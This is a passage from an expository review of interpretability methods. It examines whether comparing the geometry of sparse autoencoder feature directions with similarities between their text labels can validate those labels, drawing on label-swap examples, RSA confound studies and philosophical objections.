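If decoder cosine and label similarity had a bell-shaped joint distribution, these rates would roughly correspond to correlations of about 0.26 for SAEExplainer's labels, 0.12 for Claude's and −0.17 for the default ones. The real distribution may well have a different shape, and the default labels could have a positive match score overall while failing badly among the most distant pairs. A single correlation over all pairs could easily hide such a failure, which is a good reason to look at the distant pairs separately.

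### Whether better labels collide less

If collisions are a sign of bad labels, they should become rarer as labels improve. He and colleagues also ran first-order tests, so one can check this.

In one test on the same layer, a language model wrote ten sentences from a label alone, and the score was the share of sentences that raised the feature's activation above half its recorded maximum. The default labels scored 33.9%, Claude's 55.7% and SAEExplainer's 58.4%. In another test, three people read a label and chose which of two similar texts had activated the feature. They chose correctly for an average of 31.00 out of 50 features with the default labels, 40.67 with Claude's and 43.67 with SAEExplainer's, compared with the 25 expected from guessing.

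The three sets of labels rank in the same order on both tests and on the collision rate. Bai and colleagues' experiment lacked this kind of comparison, and it favours the narrower view. But with only three sets, any given order would occur by chance one time in six. The collision rates also come from a single layer of a single model.

The results for the default labels also show why a better collision rate can't confirm that a set of labels is correct. Shuffled labels would have had a lower collision rate, but they could hardly have helped people choose the right text more often than by guessing, as the default labels did.

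The gap between Claude's labels and SAEExplainer's is harder to interpret. SAEExplainer's collision rate was 44% lower, but its score for generated sentences was less than three points higher. SAEExplainer makes labels from decoder directions, so its labels are likely to differ when the directions do, whether or not they are accurate. Claude's labels came from activating texts, so the fall from 15.92% to 6.66% is cleaner evidence that better labels collide less.

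These rates also give a rough idea of how many collisions are false alarms. If all of Claude's labels were good, good labels would collide 6.66% of the time, and about 42% of the default labels' collisions would have occurred even with good labels. If all of SAEExplainer's labels were good instead, the figure would be 23%. Both sets surely contain some bad labels, which would make the true share lower. If a quarter of the collisions were false alarms, a list of them would still help someone decide which labels to re-examine, but it would not justify rejecting a label without a further check.

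### A fault that shows only side by side

Comparing features in pairs can also reveal faults that don't show when each feature is examined alone. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a visual tool for diagnosing errors in the labels that language models give SAE features. Three interpretability researchers used it on an SAE with 16,384 features, trained on Gemma-2-9B. In the first stage, the tool selects pairs of features with a decoder cosine above 0.40 and displays each pair's activating texts together.

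One of the researchers noticed that feature 13143 was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", while feature 13256 was active only on "state". The first feature seemed to cover every "sta-" word except "state". Each label accurately described its own feature's texts, so the researcher could see this arbitrary gap only by reading the two labels together.

This is good evidence for comparing features side by side, but weaker evidence that a mismatch reveals bad labels. The fault was in the SAE, which had divided one pattern at an arbitrary point, and rewriting the labels would not fix it. A second-order comparison would probably have treated the pair as a match, because the tool had selected the two features for their fairly close decoder directions, and a label about "sta-" words is fairly similar to a label about "state". A person had to read the texts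 to see the problem.

Arbitrary splits of this sort seem to be rare. The three researchers' sessions ended with 57, 18 and 42 features in that category. These are probably undercounts, because the sessions identified only 23% to 44% of the splits in a reference set that one of the paper's authors labelled with help from a language model.

A much larger group of features were active on a jumble of texts with no common pattern. This group contained between 7,100 and 7,700 features in each session, nearly half of the total. Only about 800 to 1,430 features had labels that missed a pattern present in the texts. Most of these judgments came from a classifier that extended the researchers' own judgments to features they hadn't inspected, and Kim and colleagues found that it agreed poorly with the reference set. But if even half of the judgments on jumbled features are right, thousands of features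 in this SAE have no accurate short label. Two such features might well collide, and replacing the explainer would help little.

### When the distance is at fault

A mismatch can also occur between two sound features with good labels, if decoder distance reflects something that the labels don't describe. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026) found a case of this in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, while studying how much of the preceding text a feature draws on. They computed how strongly a small change at each earlier position would alter the feature's activation, then took the entropy of that influence across positions. The result, *nonlocality*, is 0 bits when a single token has all the influence and 7 bits when the influence is spread evenly over a window of 128 tokens.

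Lin and colleagues found the nearest neighbours of six Gemma-2-2B features in two ways, by decoder cosine and by the similarity of label embeddings. Neighbours by decoder cosine had similar nonlocality, even when their labels seemed unrelated. Neighbours by label were about the same topic but varied widely in nonlocality.

One of the six was a feature for the name Robert, which had a nonlocality of 0.98 bits. Its three closest neighbours by decoder cosine were a feature about smoking, another feature for Robert and a feature for the word "once", all below 2 bits. Its three closest by label were the other Robert feature and two features both labelled "references to specific individuals or names", at 4.76 and 3.62 bits. The pattern was even clearer for a feature about quality and suitability, which had a nonlocality of 1.50 bits. Its three closest neighbours by decoder cosine were between 1.40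 and 1.55 bits, while its three closest by label were between 3.93 and 4.52 bits.

To explain the difference, Lin and colleagues imagine two features that both have labels about beauty. One is active on the word itself, and the other is active on passages that describe something beautiful, which depends on much more of the text. The features' decoder directions might be far apart, and a collision count would then register two accurate labels as a fault.

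A defender of the collision rate could reply that such labels are incomplete, since a good label would indicate whether a feature responds to a word or to a scene. That seems fair for the beauty features and for the two features with identical labels about names. It is much less convincing for Robert and smoking, which are close in decoder direction for no reason that a better label would obviously reveal. Six features are too few to show how common either situation is, but they do suggest that some mismatches result from a systematic difference between the two measures, and errors of that kind would not cancel out in a larger sample.

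The SAEs used in He and colleagues' collision test are another reason for caution. An SAE feature also has an encoder direction, which determines when the feature is active, and labels written from activating texts describe when it is active. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measured the cosine between each feature's encoder and decoder directions. It averaged about 0.8 in most layers of the SAEs for Gemma-2-9B but was much lower in the Llama Scope SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, the family that He and colleagues used. In those SAEs, decoder distance is a weaker guide to whether two features have similar triggers. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that similarity of decoder directions and similarity of activation patterns can vary independently, even in an SAE that reconstructs activations perfectly.

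Two features can also be closely related even when their decoder cosine is low. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) reports that features active on a large share of tokens often come in pairs with nearly opposite decoder directions, which seem to represent the two ends of one line. The cosine between them is close to -1, so they count as distant. This can't have affected the collision rates much, because if each feature has at most one opposite, 2,000 features contain at most 1,000 such pairs, or 0.5% of the distant pairs.

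### Labels that are specific but wrong

Replacing vague labels with specific ones lowers the collision rate, even if the specific details are false. Suppose an explainer changes the label of a feature that responds to HTML from "technical terms related to web development" to "Dart library calls", and the label of a feature that responds to database migrations from "technical terms related to databases" to "Oracle error codes". Both new labels are wrong, but the collision disappears because they no longer resemble each other.

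Invented details can lower the rate only so far. The cut-off $q_{90}$ comes from the same set of labels, so adding random details to all of them would make label similarity more random and move the rate towards 10%. For the rate to fall well below 10%, the labels must still reflect some of the geometry. Labels with false details but the right topic area would be enough, because pairs of features in the same area would still have fairly similar labels and make up most of the top 10%. Random details could lower the mean label similarity of distant pairs without this limit, because the mean uses absolute similarity values rather than a cut-off from the same labels.

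The training method used by He and colleagues somewhat favours narrow labels. When they raised the number of candidate labels per feature from two to ten, on a layer of Gemma-2-9B, the score for generated sentences rose but the labels became worse at describing the feature's effect on the output. They suggest that choosing candidates by their strongest activation "narrows the semantic scope" of the labels. This problem would not lower the score for generated sentences, because sentences generated from a label that names one reliable trigger will activate the feature even if it also responds to many other things.

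SAEExplainer described a Llama feature as responding to film titles that include the word "Hates". A text with several invented titles of this kind activated the feature at 12.44, far above its recorded maximum of 2.969. The label clearly names something that activates the feature, but we can't tell from this text whether "hates" would also activate it outside a film title.

Labels can also be too narrow without any special training, because most explainers are given only the texts that activate a feature most strongly. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that labels written this way tend to have higher precision than recall. Their recall is lower because they miss many of the weaker activations.

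Differently worded labels can even suggest distinctions that the features don't make. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) examines five features from a single SAE whose labels all refer broadly to coffee. For each feature, it uses ten words that should activate the feature strongly according to its label, and measures how all five features respond to each list. If the labels had captured real differences, each feature would have responded most strongly to its own list, but no such pattern appeared. A comparison based on text embeddings of the labels would still count their differences in wording as differences in meaning.

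### Judging distances by labels, and labels by distances

Zhang and Wang used decoder cosine to find redundant features, counting pairs at 0.7 or above as redundant, and validated that measure with labels. The collision rate from He and colleagues instead uses decoder cosine to judge labels, so each check depends on what the other is meant to test.

He et al. found that the most distant features tended to have unusually similar default labels on Neuronpedia, and took this as a reason to doubt the labels. If Zhang and Wang had found the same mismatch, they would have had a reason to doubt decoder cosine instead.

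Deciding which is at fault requires evidence other than the distances and the label similarities. Zhang and Wang offer an argument of this kind, that the decoder direction determines what a feature contributes while the encoder only controls when it does so. But most labels describe when a feature is active. The generated-sentence test by He and colleagues is more useful because it measures activations on new text and doesn't use distances between features. The default labels did worst on both that test and collisions, which is a good reason to blame the labels for much of the excess. A researcher would still have to test both labels in any particular collision this way to find out which one is wrong, if either is.

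## Can wrong labels produce the same match?

A false label such as "Dart library calls" for a feature that responds to HTML at least names the right topic. Sceptics about second-order comparison claim that labels can get even the topic wrong and still match the network well. The match score depends only on dissimilarities, so it stays the same if someone moves the labels to the wrong features while keeping the relations among them.

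### Wrong labels for the four features

We can test this on the worked example with dog breeds, cats, Python errors and JavaScript syntax, where the correct labels gave a Spearman correlation of 0.486. Suppose the explainer swaps the two animal labels, so that feature A gets "cats" and feature B gets "dog breeds". Or suppose it makes a much worse mistake and gives A "Python errors", B "JavaScript syntax", C "dog breeds" and D "cats". In both cases the feature ranks stay the same and only the label ranks change.

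| Pair | Feature rank | Label rank, animals exchanged | Squared difference | Label rank, topics exchanged | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 1 | 1 (cat–dog) | 0 | 2 (Python–JavaScript) | 1 |
| CD | 2 | 2 (Python–JavaScript) | 0 | 1 (dog–cat) | 1 |
| BD | 3 | 4 (dog–JavaScript) | 1 | 6 (JavaScript–cat) | 9 |
| AD | 4 | 6 (cat–JavaScript) | 4 | 3 (Python–cat) | 1 |
| AC | 5 | 3 (cat–Python) | 4 | 5 (Python–dog) | 0 |
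| BC | 6 | 5 (dog–Python) | 1 | 4 (JavaScript–dog) | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 10 when the animals are exchanged and to 16 when the topics are, so the scores are

$$1 - \frac{10}{35} = 0.714 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - \frac{16}{35} = 0.543$$

Both scores are higher than the score for the correct labels, even though every label in the second case is wrong. For example, a feature for dog breeds has a label about Python.

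There are 24 ways to assign four labels to four features. Eight of them put both animal labels on one topic's features and both programming labels on the other's.

| Labels given to A, B, C, D | Correct labels | Match score |
|---|---|---|
| dog, cat, JavaScript, Python | 2 | 0.943 |
| Python, JavaScript, cat, dog | 0 | 0.771 |
| JavaScript, Python, dog, cat | 0 | 0.771 |
| cat, dog, Python, JavaScript | 2 | 0.714 |
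| cat, dog, JavaScript, Python | 0 | 0.714 |
| Python, JavaScript, dog, cat | 0 | 0.543 |
| JavaScript, Python, cat, dog | 0 | 0.543 |
| dog, cat, Python, JavaScript | 4 | 0.486 |

The correct assignment has the lowest score of the eight. The other 16 assignments, which split up the topics, all score 0.371 or less and average −0.343. A high score therefore shows that A and B belong together and so do C and D, but not which pair is the animals. The correct labels also have a high Pearson correlation, 0.94, but this doesn't identify the animals either, because all eight assignments have correlations between 0.91 and 0.99.

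The example is contrived. The correct labels come last only because the order of the pairs that cross from animals to code is close to arbitrary. But wrong assignments can also score higher than the correct one on real data. *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems* (2019) took concepts that occur in a large body of text, a collection of images and a collection of sounds, and correlated the similarities between concepts in one of these systems with those in another. Some imperfect mappings between the systems had a higher correlation than the correct one. The paper calls these "misleading mappings" and attributes them to differences in structure between the systems.

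### When relabelling changes nothing

The sceptic's argument has an exact form. Suppose feature *i* gets the label that belongs to feature π(*i*), where π is some reassignment of the labels. Let $d(i,j)$ be the dissimilarity between the correct labels of features *i* and *j*. The reassignment leaves the label RDM unchanged if

$$d(\pi(i), \pi(j)) = d(i,j) \quad \text{for every pair } i, j$$

A distance-preserving map from correct labels to wrong ones leaves the same numbers in the same places in the table, so every statistic computed from the two tables stays the same. Spearman's correlation stays the same even if the map preserves only the rank order of the distances.

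Suppose a network has seven features, one for each day of the week, and the dissimilarity between two labels depends only on how many days apart they are, counting around the circle. If the explainer moves every label forward one day, all seven labels are wrong but the match score is unchanged. Six such shifts and seven reflections have this effect on the score. One of the reflections keeps Sunday in place and swaps Monday with Saturday, Tuesday with Friday and Wednesday with Thursday.

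A defender can reply that few sets of features are so regular. If there are at least three labels and no two pairs have the same dissimilarity, exact symmetry is impossible. For the table to stay unchanged, every pair of labels would have to map onto itself. Label 1 is in both pair 1–2 and pair 1–3, so it could only map onto itself, and the same is true of every other label.

Near-misses also become easier to tell apart as the set grows, because each item has more relations to the rest. Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, simulated this by scattering points at random over a square, making a copy with each point slightly displaced, and giving an algorithm only the distances within each set. The algorithm strengthens a proposed pairing between two points when their distances to other, already paired points are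 similar. With a displacement they describe as 0.3% noise, it recovered the whole matching in fewer than half of the runs with 3 points, in 74% with 5 and in 92% with 15. *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems* found the same tendency in real data, where a mapping's correlation tracked its accuracy more closely as the number of concepts increased.

This is a good reply to the weekday example, but the simulation gives little assurance about interpretability data, where the geometries agree much more loosely. The coordinates ran from 0 to 1,000, so if the percentage refers to that range, 0.3% noise moves a point by about 3 units in each direction. The distances in the original and the copy would then correlate at above 0.999, whereas Zhang and Wang found 0.42 for SAE features. Raising the noise to just 0.6% cut the rate of complete success with 15 points to 17%. That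 is still far better than random guessing, which would be right about once in 1.3 trillion tries, and some of the failures may be due to the algorithm, because it usually found either all of the pairs or none.

### Close neighbours remain interchangeable

A second problem with large sets of features is that swapping the labels of two very similar features leaves the pattern of similarities almost unchanged, however irregular the rest of the set is. Adding more features doesn't fix this.

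Suppose the text embedding gives label *i* a vector $u_i$ of length 1, so that the dissimilarity of two labels is $1 - u_i \cdot u_k$. If features *i* and *j* exchange labels, their dissimilarity to each other stays the same. Their dissimilarity to any third label *k* changes by

$$|(u_i - u_j) \cdot u_k| \le |u_i - u_j| = \sqrt{2\,d(i,j)}$$

The closer two labels are, the less exchanging them can change the label similarities. For example, if one feature is for the word "panic", another is for descriptions of panic, and their labels are only 0.02 apart, no entry can change by more than 0.2. Most will change by far less, because a label about tax law or butterflies is about equally far from both. In a set of 2,000 features, the exchange affects 3,996 of the 1,999,000 pairs, or 0.2%. The match score would hardly change, and it might rise, as it did when "cats" and "dog breeds" changed places.

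One can make many such exchanges at once. Suppose the 2,000 features form 400 tight groups of five, and the dissimilarity between features in different groups depends only on which groups they are in. Rearranging the labels within groups leaves 99.8% of the table unchanged. Each group has 120 possible orders, so there are 120⁴⁰⁰ (about 10⁸³²) such labellings, and nearly all of them give most features the wrong label.

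The harmless labellings are a minute share of all possible ones. There are roughly 10⁵⁷³⁵ ways to assign 2,000 labels, so a random one would fall in the harmless set less than once in 10⁴⁹⁰⁰ tries. That would settle the matter if explainers assigned labels at random, but an explainer reads the excerpts that activate a feature. Neighbouring features often have similar excerpts, so its mistakes will tend to be labels that would have suited a neighbour. Such mistakes hardly affect the score, and a permutation test does little to rule them out because it compares the labels only with randomly shuffled ones.

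### How a score over all pairs dilutes errors

Labels that belong somewhere else entirely lower the score, but only slightly if there are few of them. Each label enters *n* − 1 of the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 2/*n* of them. With 2,000 features, that's 0.1%. If the correct labels score 0.42, replacing one with nonsense would lower the score by about 0.0004.

The calculation for an explainer that gets one label in six wrong also applies to shuffled labels. If someone shuffles a random tenth of the 2,000 labels among their features, about 81% of the pairs keep both of their original labels, and the expected score falls from 0.42 to about 0.34.

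This calculation assumes that pairs with a shuffled label contribute no correlation on average, and that the tendency is equally strong throughout the set, so the untouched pairs are typical. Shuffling doesn't change the overall spread of label dissimilarities, because it only rearranges the same numbers in the table. On these assumptions, shuffling a share *w* of the labels multiplies the score by (1 − *w*)².

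| Labels shuffled | Pairs untouched | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.42 |
| 1% | 98% | 0.41 |
| 5% | 90% | 0.38 |
| 10% | 81% | 0.34 |
| 20% | 64% | 0.27 |
| 30% | 49% | 0.21 |

A set of labels with 200 gross errors would score 0.34, much like a clean set from a network whose geometry follows meaning a little less closely. The score would fall even less if the wrong labels came from near neighbours instead of random places.

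A researcher can partly fix this by taking only the 1,999 pairs that include a particular label and correlating their dissimilarities with the matching row of the feature RDM. A wrong label picked at random from the set would bring this correlation to around zero, so the error would no longer be hidden among two million other pairs. The check works less well when the wrong label is close in meaning to the right one. A feature for the word "panic" and one for descriptions of panic have nearly the same row of dissimilarities, so either label would give nearly the same correlation. A low correlation is also ambiguous, because a correctly labelled feature may have an unusual decoder direction.

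### Predicting properties that words don't have

The examples so far are invented or simulated, but researchers studying word embeddings have tested deliberately wrong descriptions on real data. *Prediction is not Explanation* (Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues, 2025) examines a popular method for finding out what such embeddings contain. Researchers collect properties that people associate with words, such as "is a bird" for "raven", and train a regression to predict the properties from each word's vector. If the predictions are good, they conclude that the embedding contains the properties.

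Herasimchyk and colleagues used vectors from the input layer of BERT, an older language model, and three collections of properties. The McRae collection lists 2,526 properties for 541 nouns, and the Buchanan collection is similar but larger. The Binder collection has about 530 words that people rated on scales such as brightness and taste, and the team used 62 of these scales. They scored the first two collections with F1, which combines precision and recall, on the ten properties that the regression ranked highest. They scored Binder with Spearman's correlation.

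They then replaced the real properties with false ones. In one control, each word kept the same number of properties, but the properties were random. In another, the value for each word and property was the difference in letter count between the word and the property's name.

| Collection | Prediction score: real | Random | Word length | Neighbours kept: real | Random | Word length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
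| McRae | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Buchanan | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Binder | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

On the Binder data, the regression predicted differences in word length almost as well as it predicted what people think about the words. Herasimchyk and colleagues suspect that this is because many of the word-length values are tied. On the McRae data, the regression scored only 0.10 for random properties, but the limit was also low, since it scored only 0.13 even with the random properties themselves as input. For the real properties, it scored 0.25 from BERT's vectors and 0.27 with the properties themselves as input. A score on its own is therefore weak evidence of whether the properties are real.

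A third control replaced only the categories in each word's McRae properties with random ones, so a raven might be listed as a fruit, a musical instrument and a building instead of a bird, an animal and a scavenger. The score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. The drop was probably small largely because the nouns have 13.4 properties on average and all the others were still correct. Even so, describing a raven as a fruit is a serious error, and errors like it barely lowered the score.

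These are tests of prediction, and a match score involves no prediction. The right-hand half of the table is closer to a second-order comparison. It takes each word's ten nearest neighbours according to the real or false properties, and gives the share that are still among its nearest neighbours according to the predicted properties. On this measure the real properties did clearly better than both kinds of false ones in every collection, and the word-length trick that worked well on the Binder data dropped to 0.30 against 0.56. So a measure based on relations separated real properties from false ones where a measure of prediction had not, which counts in favour of second-order comparison.

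Herasimchyk and colleagues nevertheless argue that the embeddings and the property lists share a geometry, but that this geometry doesn't identify the properties behind it. Two birds may have similar vectors because both fly, because both have feathers or because people write about them in similar contexts. They don't report how well neighbours were preserved when ravens were relabelled as fruit, which would have been the most useful number for judging labels that are partly right.

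### Descriptions trained to be reversible

The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present the sceptic's problem in a purer form. If *V* is the model that turns an activation *h* into text and *R* is the one that turns the text back, training reduces the average squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

This objective rewards any text from which *R* can recover the activation, even if the text is unreadable or false of the activation. If *V* swapped "dog" and "JavaScript" everywhere and *R* learned to undo the swap, the error would be exactly the same. The same holds for any reversible code, so this objective has far more symmetries than a match score does. In a second-order comparison, a text embedding not trained for the purpose fixes the distances between labels, and a wrong set of labels has to reproduce those distances to get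 the same match.

Other parts of the training keep the text readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both models on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. After this step alone, the reconstructions explain 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. They then train for reconstruction, with a penalty that keeps *V* from drifting far from its starting behaviour. In early experiments without the summaries, the descriptions in some runs degenerated into garbled text while the reconstruction of the activations kept improving.

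With the summaries and the penalty in place, the descriptions are much better than the objective alone would guarantee. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. These changes should have disrupted a code that depended on exact wording, but reconstruction became only slightly worse.

Paraphrasing can't expose a code that swaps whole meanings, because "JavaScript" would still stand for dogs in French, but another of their experiments can. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The team changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, along with related words. They used *R* to turn the old and new versions into activations, then added the difference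 to the model's own activation. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and its most common endings were "mouse" and "house". If "mouse" had stood for something else, the couplet should have ended differently. The method succeeded only about half the time, but it tests what an individual word corresponds to in the network, which relations among descriptions can't establish.

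False details are harder to remove. The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstruction improved to explain 60% to 80% of the variance. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, losing a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than losing a false one. But losing a false claim that was related to the text did more harm than losing an unrelated one. A claim that names the wrong king from the right dynasty seems to help *R* place the reconstruction in the right region of activation space, much as giving a feature its neighbour's label keeps it in roughly the right place in a label RDM. These trends were noisy, and the team considers reconstruction only a weak check on any single claim.

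### Whether position can fix meaning

Philosophers would recognise swapping "dog" and "JavaScript" as a version of the objection to Paul Churchland's view that concepts are positions in a space. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore (1999) argue that a position means nothing until someone has said what the dimensions of the space stand for.

Fodor and Lepore take up Churchland's example of a space in which each point represents a face and nearby points represent faces that look alike. This works if the dimensions are things like the width of the nose. If one of them is the weight of the face's owner instead, nearby points no longer represent faces that look alike. The interpretation of the dimensions therefore has to come from outside the space. Perhaps a dimension stands for redness because red things cause high values on it. Fodor and Lepore then ask why the concept of a dog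 shouldn't get its meaning from dogs in the same direct way, regardless of its position in the space.

The equivalent direct route for labels is to check what activates a feature or how the feature affects the output. If a researcher needs those tests to anchor the comparison, it's unclear what the comparison adds.

Fodor and Lepore also object to the step from brain states to meanings, which Churchland took when he welcomed Laakso and Cottrell's method. The dimensions of a neural space are neurons, so even a perfect way to match states across brains would not show that matching states have matching meanings. Fodor and Lepore say that Churchland gives no argument that they do. Anyone who treats the geometry of decoder directions as a geometry of meanings needs an argument for the same step.

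The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* entry says that Churchland answered one part of the challenge, since Laakso and Cottrell's measures work for networks with very different structures. The other part is unresolved, according to the entry, because similarity alone may not determine what a word refers to. The entry also describes a difficulty raised by the philosopher Calvo Garzón. If everything a person knows contributes to a concept, two people's concepts of a grandmother will always be far apart, because they know very different things about their grandmothers.

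Goldstone and Rogosky offered their simulation as a reply to Fodor and Lepore. Goldstone and Rogosky drop the requirement that two people share exactly the same concept and ask only which concepts correspond. John thinks mushrooms grow from seeds and Joan thinks they grow from spores, but John's concept of a mushroom still has the same place among his other concepts as Joan's has among hers. The simulation shows that relations within each system of concepts can be enough to find such correspondences. Goldstone and Rogosky concede that finding them this way doesn't reveal what the concepts mean.

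That concession matters less for labels than for minds. A label is an English phrase that already has a meaning, so the researcher only has to find out which label goes with which feature. Matching them by their geometry would be enough if some available label described each feature correctly. But if a feature responds to something that no label covers, even the label whose position fits best is wrong. The two geometries might also agree for reasons that have little to do with the network, such as the texts both derive from.

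Goldstone and Rogosky's algorithm can also use direct evidence about individual pairs. They set its weight to zero in the simulations described above, but report that when they used it, direct evidence and relations strengthened each other. The four-feature example shows how this can happen. Suppose a first-order test confirms that A responds to dog breeds. Only two of the eight high-scoring assignments fit that finding, and the wrong one still scores higher, 0.943 to 0.486. If a second test confirms that C responds to Python errors, only two of the original 24 assignments remain. The correct one scores 0.486 and the other, which swaps the "cats" and "JavaScript syntax" labels, scores −0.257, so the relations determine the last two labels without further tests.

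## Can a match come from the inputs and not the model?

Wrong labels can still get a high match score if they preserve the relations among the right ones. Sceptics also argue that two systems can match because of their inputs, even when no labels are mixed up. Any set of inputs has its own pattern of similarities, and two systems that process the same inputs may both preserve it. Their RDMs would then match, but the match would be little evidence of what either system does with the inputs.

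Two networks with scrambled weights can appear to match because they were given the same inputs. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two scrambled copies of the image classifier ResNet-18 by adding different random noise to all its weights. They ran 20 photographs through the first layer of each copy and compared the results using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a close relative of RSA with a maximum of 1. The two scrambled copies scored 0.99. The intact classifier and a version of it with further training scored only 0.95, although they have far more in common.

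Photographs that are similar pixel by pixel produce similar activity in the early layers of almost any network, even one that can't recognise anything.

### The mimic effect

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) show in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* that a match can come from the inputs even when both systems have learned a task. They describe a *mimic effect*, in which two systems that respond to different properties of their inputs have matching RDMs because the properties vary together. Suppose one system represents how shiny objects are and another represents their shape. Balloons and light bulbs are alike in both shininess and shape, and dogs differ from them in both, so the two systems will have matching RDMs for these objects.

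In the simplest demonstration, the inputs are points on a plane. One system's similarities depend on the distance between two points, and the other's on the angle between them as seen from the origin. In one dataset, 50 points cluster around (1, 8) and 50 around (8, 1). The centres are 9.9 units and about 76 degrees apart, so both systems separate the clusters well and their similarities correlate strongly. In another dataset, the centres are (1, 1) and (8, 8). They are also 9.9 units apart, but they lie in the same direction from the origin, so the angle between them is zero and the correlation is low, although neither system has changed.

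Dujmović and colleagues call this dependence on the choice of inputs a *modulation effect*. Researchers can use it to detect mimicry, because a match that comes from a real similarity between two systems should persist when the inputs change.

In a test closer to practice, they trained VGG-16, another image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and ships. They computed a 10-by-10 RDM of the categories from its last convolutional layer. Then they searched for ten positions in the image, one for each category, with distances between them that correlated with the distances in the RDM. They tried random positions, kept arrangements with a correlation above 0.70, and adjusted them until it passed 0.90. Finally, they altered one pixel in every photograph, at the position for its category.

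A network trained on the altered photographs learned to rely only on the pixel. It classified perfectly when the pixel was present and close to chance when it was absent. The original network ignored the pixel. Yet on 50 photographs with the pixel (1,225 pairs), the RSA score between these two networks was near the ceiling, about as high as the score between two normally trained networks.

Other networks learned from pixels whose positions were unrelated or negatively related to the original RDM. They classified just as well but had much lower RSA scores. The match therefore came from the pixels' positions, not from a general tendency of networks that solve the same task to resemble one another.

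The comparison with cortex used recordings from two macaques that had viewed 3,200 images in eight categories, including faces, fruits and chairs. The recordings came from inferior temporal (IT) cortex, an area that supports object recognition. Dujmović and colleagues used them to compute an 8-by-8 RDM, which covers 28 distinct pairs of categories. They then added a white 5-by-5-pixel patch to each image, at positions that followed the distances in the monkeys' RDM, and trained networks from scratch on 2,432 of the altered images.

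These networks learned to use only the patch, and their accuracy without it was around chance. Their RSA score with the monkeys' cortex still equalled that of a network trained normally, first on a million images and then on the unaltered images. The monkeys had never seen the patches. The score was significantly lower when the patch positions were unrelated to the monkeys' RDM.

The similarities among eight categories are much easier to imitate than those among thousands of features, although the full table of 3,200 images gave qualitatively similar results. A more serious objection is that the experimenters used the target RDM to place the patches, and real inputs are unlikely to contain such a carefully arranged confound.

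Dujmović and colleagues answer this objection with another experiment, in which they compared networks with human IT cortex on images of human and animal faces and bodies and of natural and artificial objects. They placed the pixels by hand, without using the brain data. Pixels for animate categories were closer to one another than to those for inanimate ones, and pixels for faces were closer to one another than to those for bodies. Networks that relied on these pixels matched IT cortex as well as a normally trained network did, while networks with randomly placed pixels matched it significantly less well.

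Any property that follows the broad hierarchy of categories could therefore produce a match. Many properties follow it, since cats and dogs are more alike in shape, colour and texture than either is to a ship. The team acknowledges that the simulations can't establish that such confounds explain the similarities reported between real networks and brains. A shorter version, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024), argues that the confounds probably exist in the datasets researchers have used.

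### What labels inherit from the texts

The topics of texts also form a hierarchy. Recipes are more like other recipes than like computer code in vocabulary, punctuation and subject. An explainer bases a feature's label on the texts that activate the feature most, so similarities among those texts can carry over into the labels.

Suppose one feature fires on cooking times in recipes, another on the names of herbs in recipes, and a third on closing brackets in Python code. An explainer might label them by topic alone, as "cooking recipes", "recipes and ingredients" and "Python code". Those labels can be enough for a match, and someone who knew nothing about the model could have written them after reading the three sets of texts.

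The piles contain information about the network because the network determines which texts activate a feature. A match from such labels is evidence that features with similar decoder directions fire on similar kinds of text. It doesn't support anything in the labels beyond the kind of text.

The same objection applies to the study of monkey neurons by Lad and colleagues, because the captions behind its descriptions and the responses in its neural table come from the same images. A visual area tends to respond similarly to similar images, so the two tables could correlate even if the descriptions missed what individual neurons were tuned to. Shuffling the neurons can't rule this out, because it also separates the captions from their images.

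Captions alone may account for much of the similarity people see between pictures. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people to arrange 100 photographs of natural scenes on a screen so that similar ones were close together. In a separate session at least a week apart, the same people arranged one-sentence captions of the photographs without seeing the pictures. The average RDMs for pictures and captions had a Spearman correlation of 0.781. Between individuals, the correlation was only 0.161, because one person's arrangement contains many quirks and errors that averaging removes.

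Simkova and colleagues then used the arrangements to predict brain scans of eight other people who had viewed the photographs. They fitted a weighted combination of the 63 participants' RDMs to the RDM of each small region of cortex and tested it on held-out data. The highest average correlation was 0.363 for the picture arrangements and 0.353 for the caption arrangements. The captions still predicted activity in much the same areas when the team used only arrangements by people who had not yet seen the pictures. Short descriptions of the inputs, which nobody had written to describe a brain, thus predicted brain activity almost as well as judgments of the inputs themselves.

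*Words Are All You Need?* (Marjieh, van Rijn and colleagues, 2022) found something similar for sounds and videos as well as images. The researchers used human similarity ratings for 31,320 pairs of items. They also collected either captions, about ten per item, or short tags from people, and used language models to compute similarities from these texts. On average, the text similarities were closer to the human ratings than similarities from 611 image, audio and video networks that had no access to text. Combining text and network similarities brought them closer still.

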